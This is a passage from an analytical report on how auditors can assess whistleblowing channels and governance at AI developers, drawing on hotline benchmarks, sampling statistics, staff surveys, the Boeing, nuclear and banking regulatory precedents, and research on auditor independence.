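Two recent benchmarks cover most of the usual measures. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) uses 2.37 million reports received during 2025 by 4,052 organisations that use the hotlines or case-management software NAVEX sells. For the other, Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC (2025), surveyed 134 companies about the year to June 2025. ASIC does not sell hotlines, but it did not verify the companies' answers.

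| Measure | Formula | NAVEX median | ASIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | Reports ÷ employees × 100 | 1.65 | 0.22 (median) |
| Anonymous share | Anonymous reports ÷ all reports | 55% | Over half |
| Substantiation rate | Reports found wholly or partly correct ÷ (those + reports found incorrect) | 44% | 24% (average) |
| Days to close | Date closed − date received | 28 | 49 (average) |
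| Repeat reporters | People who had raised the same concern before ÷ all identifiable reporters | Not given | Not given |
| Retaliation claims | Reports of retaliation ÷ all reports | 3.23% | About 3% |

The more than sevenfold gap between the two medians for reports per 100 employees probably comes largely from differences in method. NAVEX asks for every contact to be counted, even a conversation in a manager's office, while ASIC asked only about disclosures through designated whistleblower channels. NAVEX also excludes customers with fewer than ten reports in the year, while ASIC's sample of 134 companies includes 30 that had none. The cutoff distorts the figures for small organisations most, since one with 500 staff needs at least 2 reports per 100 employees to be included. The median for NAVEX customers with fewer than 2,500 employees is about 3.3, and for every larger size group it is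 close to 1.

NAVEX's figure also depends on which reports its customers log. Customers who log reports from every source have a median of 2.36, and those who log only hotline and web reports have a median of 1.06. ASIC called its own figure low partly by comparing it with NAVEX's 2024 median of 2.21 for customers who log reports from every source. NAVEX's headline median for that year was 1.57. ASIC warns that the benchmarks are not directly comparable. An auditor should use the median for customers who log reports the same way the company does.

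The substantiation rate depends heavily on which reports are in the denominator. NAVEX excludes cases that the company closed for "insufficient information". If a company received 40 reports and found 10 correct, 10 incorrect and 20 impossible to decide, its rate by this formula is 50%, although it confirmed only 25% of the reports. Reports about disputed safety tests could easily end up undecided, so the auditor should ask for both percentages.

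A high share of anonymous reports can mean that staff trust the hotline to protect their identity, or that they don't trust the company with their names. Safecall (2026), another hotline vendor, reports an anonymous share of 56%, almost the same as NAVEX's. Anonymous reports are harder to confirm. NAVEX's customers substantiated a median of 34% of them, compared with 50% of named reports, perhaps partly because only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to follow up.

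Short investigations are also hard to interpret. In ASIC's survey, the four companies that averaged less than three weeks per investigation substantiated 15% of reports, while slower companies averaged between 26% and 33%. Four companies is a small sample, and they may have received simpler complaints, but rushed investigations would produce the same pattern.

Retaliation claims are usually compared with all reports, but they need to be compared with the number of reporters who gave their names. Those are the people a manager could easily punish. If a company receives 75 reports, only ten of them from named reporters, and two of those ten later complain of retaliation, the claims amount to under 3% of reports, which looks ordinary, but 20% of named reporters. NAVEX's customers substantiated only 16% of retaliation claims, which could mean that most were unfounded or that retaliation is hard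 to prove.

Repeat reporters are harder to count because the company can't always tell whether anonymous reports came from the same person. They are still worth counting among named staff, because someone who raises the same concern twice probably thinks the company didn't deal with it the first time.

### Do few reports mean few problems?

Many managers assume that more reports mean more problems. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, tested this idea on nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 American listed companies, all of them NAVEX customers. The records run from 2004 to 2017, according to an article by Welch in Security Magazine. The researchers could see details such as the type of complaint, how much information it contained and how often managers looked at it, but not names or anything that reporters had typed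 in their own words. About 55% of the reports concerned human resources matters such as harassment. Only 0.7% concerned accounting, although Congress had required listed companies to set up these systems for accounting complaints.

They then compared each company's volume of reports with the government fines and major lawsuits it faced afterwards, using regression to allow for other differences between the companies. Companies with more reports had fewer fines and lawsuits, and paid less when they had them. This is what we would expect if reports helped managers fix problems early, and the opposite of what we would expect if more reports simply meant more wrongdoing.

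CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the researchers' summary of an earlier version of the study with about 900 companies, compares companies whose use of internal reporting systems differed by one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically vary. The heavier user had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences grew to 6.9% and 20.4%. Heavier use did not seem to be associated with more reports to outside regulators.

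The link between more reports and fewer lawsuits is a correlation, because nobody assigned companies at random to receive more reports. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower hotlines* quotes the researchers' finding that companies with weaker governance, weaker internal controls or very rapid growth used their systems less. A well-run company may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for reasons unrelated to those reports. Regression can adjust for this only as far as the researchers could measure how well each company was run.

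The researchers can fairly reply that the most obvious hidden factor, the amount of wrongdoing, should increase both reports and lawsuits. They found instead that companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits, which makes it hard to maintain that a busy hotline is generally a bad sign. But the study can't show that a company would face fewer lawsuits if it persuaded more of its staff to report.

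The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but NAVEX supplied the data and has used the findings in its marketing. Other researchers can't easily repeat the study because NAVEX owns the records. Every company studied was a NAVEX customer, so the study compares heavy users with light users and includes no company without a hotline.

ASIC's survey, which is independent of NAVEX, supports one part of the argument, that the number of reports depends on what the company does to encourage them. Among companies with at least 5,000 staff, the median was 0.45 reports per 100 employees where staff were regularly trained on the channel and 0.05 where they had no training. But ASIC did not measure fines or lawsuits, so its survey isn't a replication.

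An auditor therefore has good reason to reject the argument "we had only three reports, so we have few problems", but not to conclude that a company with few reports must be hiding something. ASIC lists innocent explanations for a year without reports: the company may be small, its managers may settle problems informally, or its work may carry little risk. Of the 30 companies with no reports, 17 had fewer than 1,000 staff. Two had more than 5,000, which makes their lack of reports harder to explain. A frontier developer could offer some of these explanations, but it would struggle to claim that its work carries little risk.

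### An invented company with 75 reports

Suppose an AI developer with 5,000 employees compares itself with a benchmark of 1.5 reports per 100 employees a year, or 75 reports. It received 75 last year, 8 of them about AI safety, and its compliance team tells the board that the reporting channel is working normally.

The total number of reports is weak evidence for that. The middle half of NAVEX's customers had between about 0.7 and 4.4 reports per 100 employees, which would be 35 to 218 reports at a company of this size. At ASIC's median rate, the company would have had 11.

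Neither benchmark has a category for AI safety. The nearest one in NAVEX's data, product quality and safety, makes up 0.69% of all reports, which would be about half a report out of 75. That share is a poor baseline for judging whether eight in 75 is high, because NAVEX's largest customer groups are retailers and health care organisations, whose staff rarely encounter dangerous AI models.

The auditor would learn more from knowing what share of the people who saw a safety concern reported it. Suppose the company surveys its 5,000 staff, 2,500 answer, and 100 of them say they saw a safety concern during the year. If the people who didn't answer are similar, about 200 people saw one. Assuming that each of the 8 reports came from a different person in that group, 8 of the 200, or 4%, used the channel.

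The survey could be biased in either direction. People who saw something alarming may be more eager to answer than their colleagues, or more afraid to do so.

| Compared with colleagues, staff who saw a concern were | Estimated number who saw one | Share who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as likely to answer | About 102 | About 8% |
| Equally likely to answer | 200 | 4% |
| Half as likely to answer | About 385 | About 2% |

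In the last row, each of the 100 answers counts double to make up for the people who stayed silent, which gives 200 out of 2,600 staff, or about 8%. The auditor can't tell from the answers alone which row is right, so she should give the board the range of 2% to 8% and explain what it depends on.

The 4% figure is also correct only if eight different people filed the reports. If one engineer filed four of them and four other people filed one each, only five people used the channel, and the figure falls to 2.5%. Many of the 200 people may also have noticed the same problems. If they noticed 20 separate problems and the reports covered six, 30% of the problems reached the channel. That percentage is more relevant to safety, because a company needs only one good report of each danger. Some people who didn't use the channel may have told a manager who quickly fixed the problem, so the auditor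 needs to know what people saw and what they did about it.

The auditor should also be careful with trends. Even if staff are just as likely to report as before, a company that averages eight safety reports a year will get four or fewer about one year in ten. A fall to four next year would therefore not be enough to tell the board that concerns have halved.

### How many files to read

For some questions the auditor can read a random sample of case files. Suppose she checks 30 files for missed deadlines and finds none. If the company missed the deadline in one case out of ten, the chance of drawing 30 clean files would be 0.9^30, or about 4%, which is low enough for her to rule out that rate. If it missed one in twenty, the chance would be about 21%, so she can't rule out that rate.

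The chance is exactly 5% at a failure rate of 9.5%, so she can say with 95% confidence that the company missed its deadline in fewer than about 10% of cases. Dividing 3 by the number of clean files gives approximately the same limit, so she would need about 300 clean files to bring it down to 1%.

This calculation assumes a large number of files. The invented company has only 75, so a sample of 30 covers 40% of them and the result is somewhat stronger. At the same level of confidence, at most five of the 75 are late.

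Even so, a random sample is a poor way to check the eight safety cases, because it would contain only about three of them. If the company had mishandled just one of the eight, she would have a 60% chance of missing it. That case might be the most important of all, so she should read all eight in full and sample the other 67. She should also read every retaliation claim in full.

Reading a safety case in full includes checking the quality of the investigation, since a careless one can still meet every deadline. If all eight are sound, the auditor can conclude that the company handled that year's safety cases properly. She can conclude much less about next year, because a process that mishandles nearly a third of safety cases would still get eight in a row right about 5% of the time.

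### When a measure becomes a target

Companies already use these figures to judge their own channels. In ASIC's survey, 61% tracked the volume of reports as a performance indicator, 37% the time taken to resolve them and 34% the substantiation rate. Anyone whose bonus depends on one of these numbers can improve it without improving the channel:

- **Volume:** In NAVEX's *Whistleblowers are a sign of healthy companies*, Stubben and Welch write that many leadership teams had a stated goal of zero reports. They point out that a company can reach it by not telling staff that the channel exists. A company that wants a high number can log routine questions about holiday pay.
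- **Anonymous share:** The company can make the anonymous form hard to find. The share falls, and the most frightened people say nothing.
- **Substantiation rate:** Handlers can mark difficult cases as "insufficient information", which takes them out of the formula.
- **Days to close:** Handlers can pass a case to another department and close it the same day. NAVEX's customers closed between 15% and 25% of cases in each category within 24 hours, and NAVEX says that all too often such cases are still under investigation elsewhere.
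- **Repeat reporters:** Handlers can open a new file each time without linking it to the old one.
- **Retaliation claims:** Human resources can record them as disputes about performance.

None of these requires anyone to falsify a record. The auditor should therefore calculate the figures herself from the raw log, using the same definitions every year. She should ask for an explanation of any sudden change in the number of cases in one category, particularly if it follows a new target.

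An auditor can also pair measures that are hard to manipulate together. If cases close faster, she can check whether more of them reopen, and if the substantiation rate rises, she can check what the company did about the reports it confirmed. NAVEX's customers took no action on 13.7% of confirmed reports in 2025, and a higher share at an AI developer would be worth asking about.

### What AI developers publish

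An outsider can't do any of this for a frontier developer. None of the six companies in AIWI's undated table publishes the outcomes of reports, and the quarterly reports that SB 53 requires stay inside the company.

AIWI wants companies to publish more than the usual measures, including the share of whistleblowers who later left, how many appealed, and whether staff know about the channel and trust it. The departure figure would be especially useful if tracked over several years. AIWI argues that a company that takes whistleblowing seriously should already be collecting these figures, so publishing them would take little extra work. Companies in other industries do publish some case statistics. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which did so.

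AI developers have two reasonable objections to publishing these figures. If a company receives eight safety reports a year, a line such as "one substantiated, reporter has left" could identify the person to everyone on her team. The first company to publish might also look worse than rivals that publish nothing, because many readers take a high number as a bad sign. A company could avoid the first problem by publishing totals for three years at a time, and reduce the second by explaining how it counts. Neither objection applies to giving the figures to an auditor, who can see the files anyway.

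## What surveys, interviews and test reports can show

An auditor can survey staff, interview some of them in confidence, or submit a test report, an invented concern sent through the reporting channel to see how the company handles it. These methods can uncover problems that don't appear in the case files or figures, such as an engineer who saw a danger and kept quiet, or one who tried the hotline and couldn't get through.

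### Asking staff what they would do

A survey can reach everyone in the company cheaply. Its usefulness depends heavily on the wording, because almost anyone will answer yes to "Do you know how to raise a concern?"

| Question | What the auditor learns | How the answers can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Your manager dismisses your warning about a model. Where would you go next? | Whether staff know the channel | A list of options would give the answer away, so people should answer in their own words |
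| Did you see a safety problem in the past year, and whom did you tell? | How many concerns never reached the channel | People disagree about what counts as a safety problem |
| What would happen to someone who reported an executive's project? | Whether staff trust the company | Many people may be repeating a rumour about one case |
| The last time you raised a concern, did anyone tell you the result? | Whether feedback reaches people | Only those who have raised a concern can answer |

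The most frightened staff may not answer a survey honestly, especially if they have to log in with a work account. The auditor should host the survey outside the company's systems and check which questions people skip. If staff in one department answer every question except the one about retaliation, the auditor should interview people there.

Randomised response is a survey method that partly overcomes self-censorship. The auditor asks, "Have you kept quiet about a safety concern because you were afraid?" Before answering, each person tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer yes whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer truthfully, so nobody can tell from a yes whether that person kept quiet. If 116 of 200 people answer yes, about 100 of them did so because they got heads. The remaining 16 are truthful yeses from the 100 or so who got tails, which gives an estimate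 of about 16%.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 200 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 30%, whereas 200 honest answers to a direct question would narrow the range to 11% to 21%. The method could work across a whole company but would be nearly useless in a safety team of 30.

Small teams are also easy to identify in the results. Auditors often withhold scores for groups of fewer than, say, ten people, but readers can sometimes calculate a withheld score from the published ones. Suppose a department has 60 respondents in four teams, and the auditor publishes the department's score and the scores of the teams of 20, 20 and 16. Anyone can then work out the score of the remaining team of four. To prevent this, the auditor has to withhold a second team's score or merge the smallest team with another.

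### Interviews, and who chooses the interviewees

Interviews can explain a bad score. Staff might distrust a hotline because of something that happened to a colleague, or because they think nobody on the other end would understand a problem with a model.

If managers choose the interviewees, the auditor will probably meet people who are happy with the company, even if nobody intends to deceive her. She should draw names herself from the full staff list and add contractors and people who left during the year. She should also ask each person whether anyone briefed them before the interview and what they were told. A company lawyer may have good reason to remind staff about trade secrets, but staff can easily take a reminder the day before an interview as a warning.

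The auditor can hide who told her what by interviewing many more people than she needs, so that meeting with her doesn't identify someone as a source. But a sentence such as "an evaluator told us that the team stopped its hacking tests early" would still narrow the source to five people. It is safer to use the interview as a lead, find the test log that confirms it, and cite only the log. She should also tell interviewees at the start what she could not keep confidential, such as evidence of an immediate danger.

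### Soltes's test of corporate hotlines

In 2017, Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, tested the hotlines of a random sample of 250 large and medium-sized American listed companies (*The Difficulty of Being Good*, 2018). He first checked whether the hotlines worked. He called the phone lines, said that he wanted to make an anonymous report, and ended the call once someone told him that he could. He also followed the links to the reporting websites.

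Soltes found at least one obstacle to reporting at 49 companies, or 20% of the sample. He couldn't test another 19, in some cases because the company kept the contact details behind a staff login, so the true share may be higher. Most of the obstacles were on websites, such as a link that led to the hotline vendor's general home page. Two phone lines were disconnected. At one company, the employee who answered didn't know that she was responsible for the hotline. She later used caller ID to ring Soltes back and offer to take his report, which was supposed to be anonymous. Another company's anonymous email address accepted messages only from the company's own email accounts.

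Soltes found that 13% of the companies' codes of conduct discouraged anonymous reporting. Such codes were more common at companies whose characteristics suggested weak financial controls, but broken reporting channels were more common at companies that seemed to have stronger controls. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a well-run company has a working hotline.

He then submitted four scripted questions through web forms or, where there was no form, by email:

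- A city councillor wants to use the company's car park for an event at his child's school, and the company may need his support on zoning later. Is that all right?
- A supervisor wants to put off paying some invoices to balance the quarter's budget. Should I go along with it?
- A photo shows a colleague at a white-supremacist rally with a swastika sign. Does this violate company policy?
- I don't drink for religious reasons, and my supervisor gives accounts to people who drink with clients. What should I do?

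Soltes spread the questions over two months and gave each company two weeks to reply. Not every company had a suitable online channel, so each question went to between 152 and 164 companies, 638 questions in all. For about 10% of them, the company either closed the question without replying or left it unanswered for two weeks. The average response time was under five days. The journal version, *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), likewise reports obstacles at a fifth of firms and late or missing responses at about 10%. Soltes concluded that it is an overstatement to say companies routinely ignore their hotlines.

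The replies were quick but inconsistent. Forty-six companies gave a definite answer about the car park without asking for more details, split almost evenly between yes and no. Two companies referred the question about invoices to human resources, which might well have missed an accounting problem.

Soltes didn't answer the companies' follow-up questions, so he didn't learn how well they investigate or how they treat the person who reported. He also left out small companies, which probably have fewer staff to run a hotline. He had planned to submit the questions by phone as well, but operators wrote down the same words so differently that he couldn't compare the results. One company's line cut him off twice, the second time while the operator was looking for the PIN he needed to follow up on his report.

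Lawyers at the researcher's university worried that false reports could amount to fraudulent misrepresentation. He therefore wrote the scripts as questions about what might happen, with words such as "suppose", and promised not to name the companies. Where a form required him to choose a role, he selected "employee" but added that he wanted to keep his actual position private. The university's ethics reviewers decided that this was not research on human subjects because he was writing to firms, though the compliance officers who spent time on his questions might see themselves as subjects.

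### Test reports at an AI developer

An auditor hired by the board can get permission beforehand, which removes much of the legal risk. She could repeat Soltes's basic checks almost unchanged. For example, OpenAI describes its Integrity Line as a 24/7 service, so she could call it at three in the morning from a personal phone. She would find out whether someone answers, whether the operator correctly records a sentence about model evaluations, and whether she can access the case later to read a reply.

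Testing how a company handles the substance of a report is riskier at a developer with only a few specialists. If the auditor invented a detailed claim about a real model, colleagues might wrongly suspect one of the specialists of writing it. At a company that is looking for a leaker, security staff might open an inquiry. The auditor should ask a general question instead, such as "Suppose someone changes a model after the safety tests. Does anyone have to repeat them before launch?" One director should hold a copy of the script and be able to stop the test before anyone questions an employee.

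The auditor should also run these tests sparingly. If handlers expect them, they may treat a real warning as a drill, and staff may trust the hotline less if they learn that some reports are fake.

### The panel that reviewed Boeing

After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an expert review of safety management at companies that certify large aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In practice this meant Boeing, which pays more than 1,000 employees to act for the FAA, for example by approving designs and carrying out inspections. The panel's findings appeared in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

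The panel, which included specialists from NASA and the FAA, worked for a year. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and the results of seven surveys by Boeing and two of its unions. It also held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each. Most were with Boeing staff at six sites, from production workers to a member of the board, and some were with FAA employees.

Boeing launched Speak Up, a confidential online reporting portal, in 2019. The panel found that staff doubted its anonymity, were unsure which of several reporting systems to use, and preferred to tell their managers. The panel couldn't verify that Boeing recorded and resolved the concerns staff raised with managers. Boeing also didn't consistently tell people the outcome of their reports.

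The way Boeing worked gave employees a plausible reason to fear retaliation. Managers who decided on pay and promotion could also be asked to investigate safety reports, including those from their own part of the company, which made some employees hesitate to report. Boeing had reorganised the staff who act for the FAA to make them more independent. The panel judged that this helped but still left room for retaliation, particularly through salaries and the ranking that determines who is furloughed first. Some of these staff said that after they raised concerns, their bosses treated them differently or gave them new assignments they hadn't asked for. Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press that the panel saw a "disconnect" between senior management and workers.

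The panel's requests went through two Boeing contacts, Boeing arranged the interviews, and some interviewees mentioned that the company's lawyers had briefed them first. If this influenced the answers, it probably made Boeing look better, which makes the critical findings more credible. The finding that many employees knew little about Boeing's safety-culture programme is also more credible because it appeared in both the union surveys and the interviews. However, the report mostly uses words such as "many" and "some" without counts, so a reader can't tell whether the fear of retaliation affected 5% of staff or half.

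Of the panel's 53 recommendations, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The panel wanted Boeing to make investigations independent enough that staff would trust them, give reporters timely feedback, explain better how Speak Up protects anonymity, and record safety concerns that staff raise informally with managers. It also wanted Boeing to survey staff regularly, report on the fixes, and bring in outside assessors. It gave the company six months to produce an action plan. In September 2024, the FAA announced in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it agreed with all 53 recommendations and was tracking the completion of each. Completing a recommendation doesn't prove that staff feel safer, so an assessor would have to go back and ask them.

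Like Boeing's delegated staff, an AI developer's safety evaluators judge their colleagues' work and are paid by the same company. An auditor could combine documents, surveys and interviews as the panel did, and ask the same questions about who investigates whom. She would have more trouble hiding her sources, though. A remark from one inspector is hard to trace among Boeing's roughly 170,000 employees, but at a developer she might have to interview everyone who works on a particular risk. Few developers have unions that could run a survey without management's involvement.

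Equity also makes interviews at AI companies harder to interpret. An employee whose shares are worth several years' salary has a reason to play down problems even if no manager has ever threatened her. If she says she trusts the reporting channel, the auditor might ask what she would do if her concern could delay the company's stock market listing.

### Nuclear inspectors and the freedom to raise concerns

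The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civil nuclear power, treats workers' willingness to speak up as part of a plant's safety. In a 1996 policy statement, it described the "safety conscious work environment" it expects, where employees feel free to raise concerns and managers review them promptly, resolve them and report back.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at operating nuclear plants. It also sends teams, traditionally about every two years, to examine how each plant finds and fixes its problems. The inspectors read a sample of the plant's problem reports and interview workers individually or in groups. They ask whether people would raise a safety concern, which routes they would use, and whether they know of anyone who faced retaliation for raising one. Workers can also take a concern straight to the NRC, whose rules prohibit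 retaliation.

If the answers are bad, the NRC can send the operator a public letter demanding an explanation. It did this in March 2016 at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, after concluding that operations staff did not feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Twenty years earlier, while the reactors at the Millstone plant in Connecticut were shut down, the NRC went further and ordered the owner to accept an independent outside body to oversee how it dealt with employees' concerns.

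An auditor at an AI developer could ask the NRC's questions almost word for word. Asking about each route separately is particularly useful, because someone may be happy to tell her manager but afraid to use the hotline. If a company has lost its staff's trust, its board could also follow the precedent of the Millstone order and voluntarily appoint an outside monitor. But no AI regulator has resident inspectors, and a private auditor can't order a company to do anything. Resident inspectors are at the plant every week, so they also hear things in the canteen that staff wouldn't tell a visitor. An auditor could get slightly closer to this by returning several times a year and publishing a contact address that the company doesn't control.

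### What the British banking regulator looked for

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has required larger banks and insurers to run internal whistleblowing channels since September 2016. Each must appoint a "whistleblowers' champion", normally a non-executive director, to oversee the channel, and must report to its board on whistleblowing at least once a year. In November 2018 the FCA published a review of how retail and wholesale banks were applying the rules. The FCA found progress and committed champions but wanted better training and clearer procedures for protecting whistleblowers. The published findings deal mainly with the banks' arrangements and offer less evidence of what ordinary staff believed.

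In 2016, Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a senior employee he had helped to recruit. At his request, the bank's security team searched for the writer but failed to identify them. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Staley £642,430 in May 2018. Barclays already had a whistleblowing procedure, but a reviewer who only read it would not have learned about the search. An auditor should ask security staff whether any executive has ever asked them to identify a whistleblower.

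AI developers could easily copy the idea of a whistleblowing champion, a director who oversees the reporting channel. An auditor could interview this director and ask when they last spoke to someone who had used the channel, or disagreed with how management handled a case. The FCA's power to fine senior bankers personally and bar them from the industry is harder to reproduce. Bankers who report also have many possible employers, while specialists in frontier model safety have few. A specialist may fear that a rival developer will hear that she is difficult, and no internal promise against retaliation can prevent that.

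### What AI company staff have said so far

Nobody appears to have published a survey, with a stated sample and response rate, of whether staff at frontier developers know and trust their reporting channels. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed the companies, not their staff, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) chose not to answer the section on whistleblowing. A company can describe its own policy accurately without knowing whether its staff trust it.

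AIWI has opened a staff survey that it developed with Coventry University. According to AIWI, employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The main part takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten more. The questions cover what people could raise concerns about, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels exist. AIWI plans to publish a report, but there are no results so far.

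To protect privacy, AIWI made every survey question optional, including the one asking for the employer's name. It may therefore not be able to say much about any one company, and it doesn't intend to rank companies. It recruits volunteers through an open invitation, so it can't calculate an ordinary response rate. People who follow a whistleblower charity are also more likely than their colleagues to have had a bad experience, or at least to have thought about one.

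AIWI also has to screen out people who pretend to work at these companies. It uses controlled entry points, trivia that insiders should know, and checks for odd patterns in how people complete the survey. AIWI tells participants that it collects no metadata, but further down the same page it explains that it monitors "metadata on survey completion" for this last check. This metadata may be harmless, but a frightened employee could reasonably want to know exactly what it includes.

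Other evidence is weaker. AIWI has also reported that many current and former insiders it interviewed did not know, understand or trust their companies' reporting systems, but it didn't give numbers. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* counts 30 anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety, and names fear of retaliation as a reason many people stay anonymous. AIWI selected these cases, and they include only people who spoke up, so they can't show how many others kept quiet. The University of Manchester has publicised research that found workplace culture stops AI engineers from acting on ethical risks they recognise. The researchers plan to test this with a larger survey, which will cover a broader population than engineers at frontier developers.

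An auditor inside a company has the staff list, so she could do better than any of these. She could print a single-use code for each employee, shuffle the codes in sealed envelopes, and let people pick their own. Each code would prove that a respondent works at the company without revealing their identity. If 300 people took an envelope and 180 of them used the code, the response rate would be 60%. Separate piles for two or three large departments would let her compare their response rates. If only 20% of the safety researchers answered, she would know to start her interviews with them.

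## Who audits, what they may see and what they publish

At most frontier developers, the company decides whether an auditor can read case files, survey staff and interview directors. It also chooses the auditor, often pays her, and may have a say in what she publishes.

### Who has the skills

No profession trains people to audit a frontier developer's governance. Five kinds of auditor could do part of the work.

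| Candidate | Main strength | Likely gap | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | Samples records, tests controls and signs opinions under professional standards | Can't judge whether a test of a model was sound | Sells advice to the same companies |
| Model evaluator | Knows how safety tests go wrong | Has little practice with board minutes or personnel files | Needs the developer's goodwill to get access to models |
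| Law firm | Interviews people and reconstructs decisions | Rarely tests whether a control worked all year | Owes its loyalty to the client, who controls the findings |
| Security firm | Reads access logs and tests launch systems | Knows little about boards or retaliation | May sell the repairs it recommends |
| Mixed team | Covers most of the subjects | Members may each assume that another checked something | Inherits the conflicts of every member |

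Accounting firms have the most experience giving opinions that outsiders rely on, but they also have the best-known conflict of interest. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work for the company, which collapsed the next year. American law now bars a listed company's financial auditor from selling it most kinds of consulting. The rule applies only to the financial auditor, so another accounting firm could review an AI developer's safety framework while advising it on other matters.

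When a law firm investigates a matter for a client, the client usually decides what to publish. In 2024 WilmerHale finished its review of OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman, after conducting dozens of interviews and examining more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a short summary stating that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but outsiders couldn't check the evidence behind that conclusion.

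Model evaluation is a small field, and some evaluators used to work for the companies they now assess. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, came from OpenAI. Some evaluators also have commercial ties to developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's task looks much like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

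A team of auditors and model evaluators suits most governance audits best. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations without enough expertise hire subcontractors or form a consortium. Someone with audit training could lead the team and sign the report, and model evaluators could judge the technical files. The two groups have to work on the same cases. Otherwise the auditors might confirm that an executive approved a release on time, and nobody would notice that she had relied on a badly flawed risk analysis.

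### A trial with polluting factories

The best experimental evidence on auditor independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories had to have an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and sent a report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of different rules. They took 473 factories and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system:

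- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Technical staff went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors who reported more accurately earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

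The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Its audits were also easier to check than governance audits, since anyone with the right instrument can measure the particles from a chimney. Still, an auditor who depends on an AI developer for her next contract has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had.

Pooled payment would be the simplest change to copy. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and an independent body could use it to hire the auditors. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said pooled or government funding would be better.

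Random assignment is harder with so few auditors and developers. It would also expose each company's secrets to more outsiders over time. Developers and evaluators have discussed a ban on embedding an evaluator at two laboratories at once, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. That would protect secrets but leave fewer people to assign. An independent body could still choose from a short list, after removing anyone with a conflict of interest, so that the developer no longer picks its own auditor.

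A second team could already check an audit by grading a random sample of the same release records and whistleblowing files without seeing the first team's grades. The teams might honestly disagree on some files, because governance involves judgement, but honest errors should fall on both sides. If the teams disagreed on eight files and the first team was kinder to the company every time, whoever commissioned the check should ask the first team for an explanation, because the chance of that happening is 1 in 256 if errors are equally likely in either direction.

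Refusing payment doesn't remove the pressure on an auditor either. METR's *Featured Research* page states that it takes no compensation for its evaluations, though companies supply access and tokens, the units in which they meter model use. METR relies on donors instead, and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer invites it, and a developer that dislikes one report may not invite it back.

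### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits also differ in how easily the company could mislead the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an auditor took on trust. At the lower levels, the auditor depends on information from the company and mostly draws conclusions about one system, while at the higher levels she takes less on trust and examines the whole organisation. The last column below applies their scale to a rule that a safety officer must approve every release.

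| Level | What the auditor does | Feasible now? | What she could conclude about the approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audits a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on the company's information | Yes, it matches the best current practice | The company has such a rule and produced an approval for this model |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on company statements and considers risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers | The officer approved the releases that the auditor chose to check, and staff accounts agree with the records |
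| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted across systems and processes | Not yet | No important use of a model, including use inside the company, bypassed the rule |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet | The approvals are genuine, and nobody hid a release or altered the records |

AAL-1 is little use for a governance audit, because it mainly covers an AI system and the auditor largely sees what the company gives her. An auditor who draws her own sample of releases and interviews staff in private works at roughly AAL-2. She could still miss a forged approval if several people told the same lie.

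This scale measures something different from the accounting profession's "reasonable" and "limited" assurance, which depend on how much evidence the auditor gathered. A financial auditor giving reasonable assurance may normally accept a record as genuine unless something makes her doubt it, whereas AAL-4 would require her to establish that it is genuine.

The levels would stop a company from presenting a two-week review as if it were a full investigation. But nobody has shown that two auditors would give the same audit the same level, and Brundage and colleagues admit that choosing the right level for a given purpose is complex. Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know what access outsiders get, but they are not neutral, because their employers would gain from more demand for audits.

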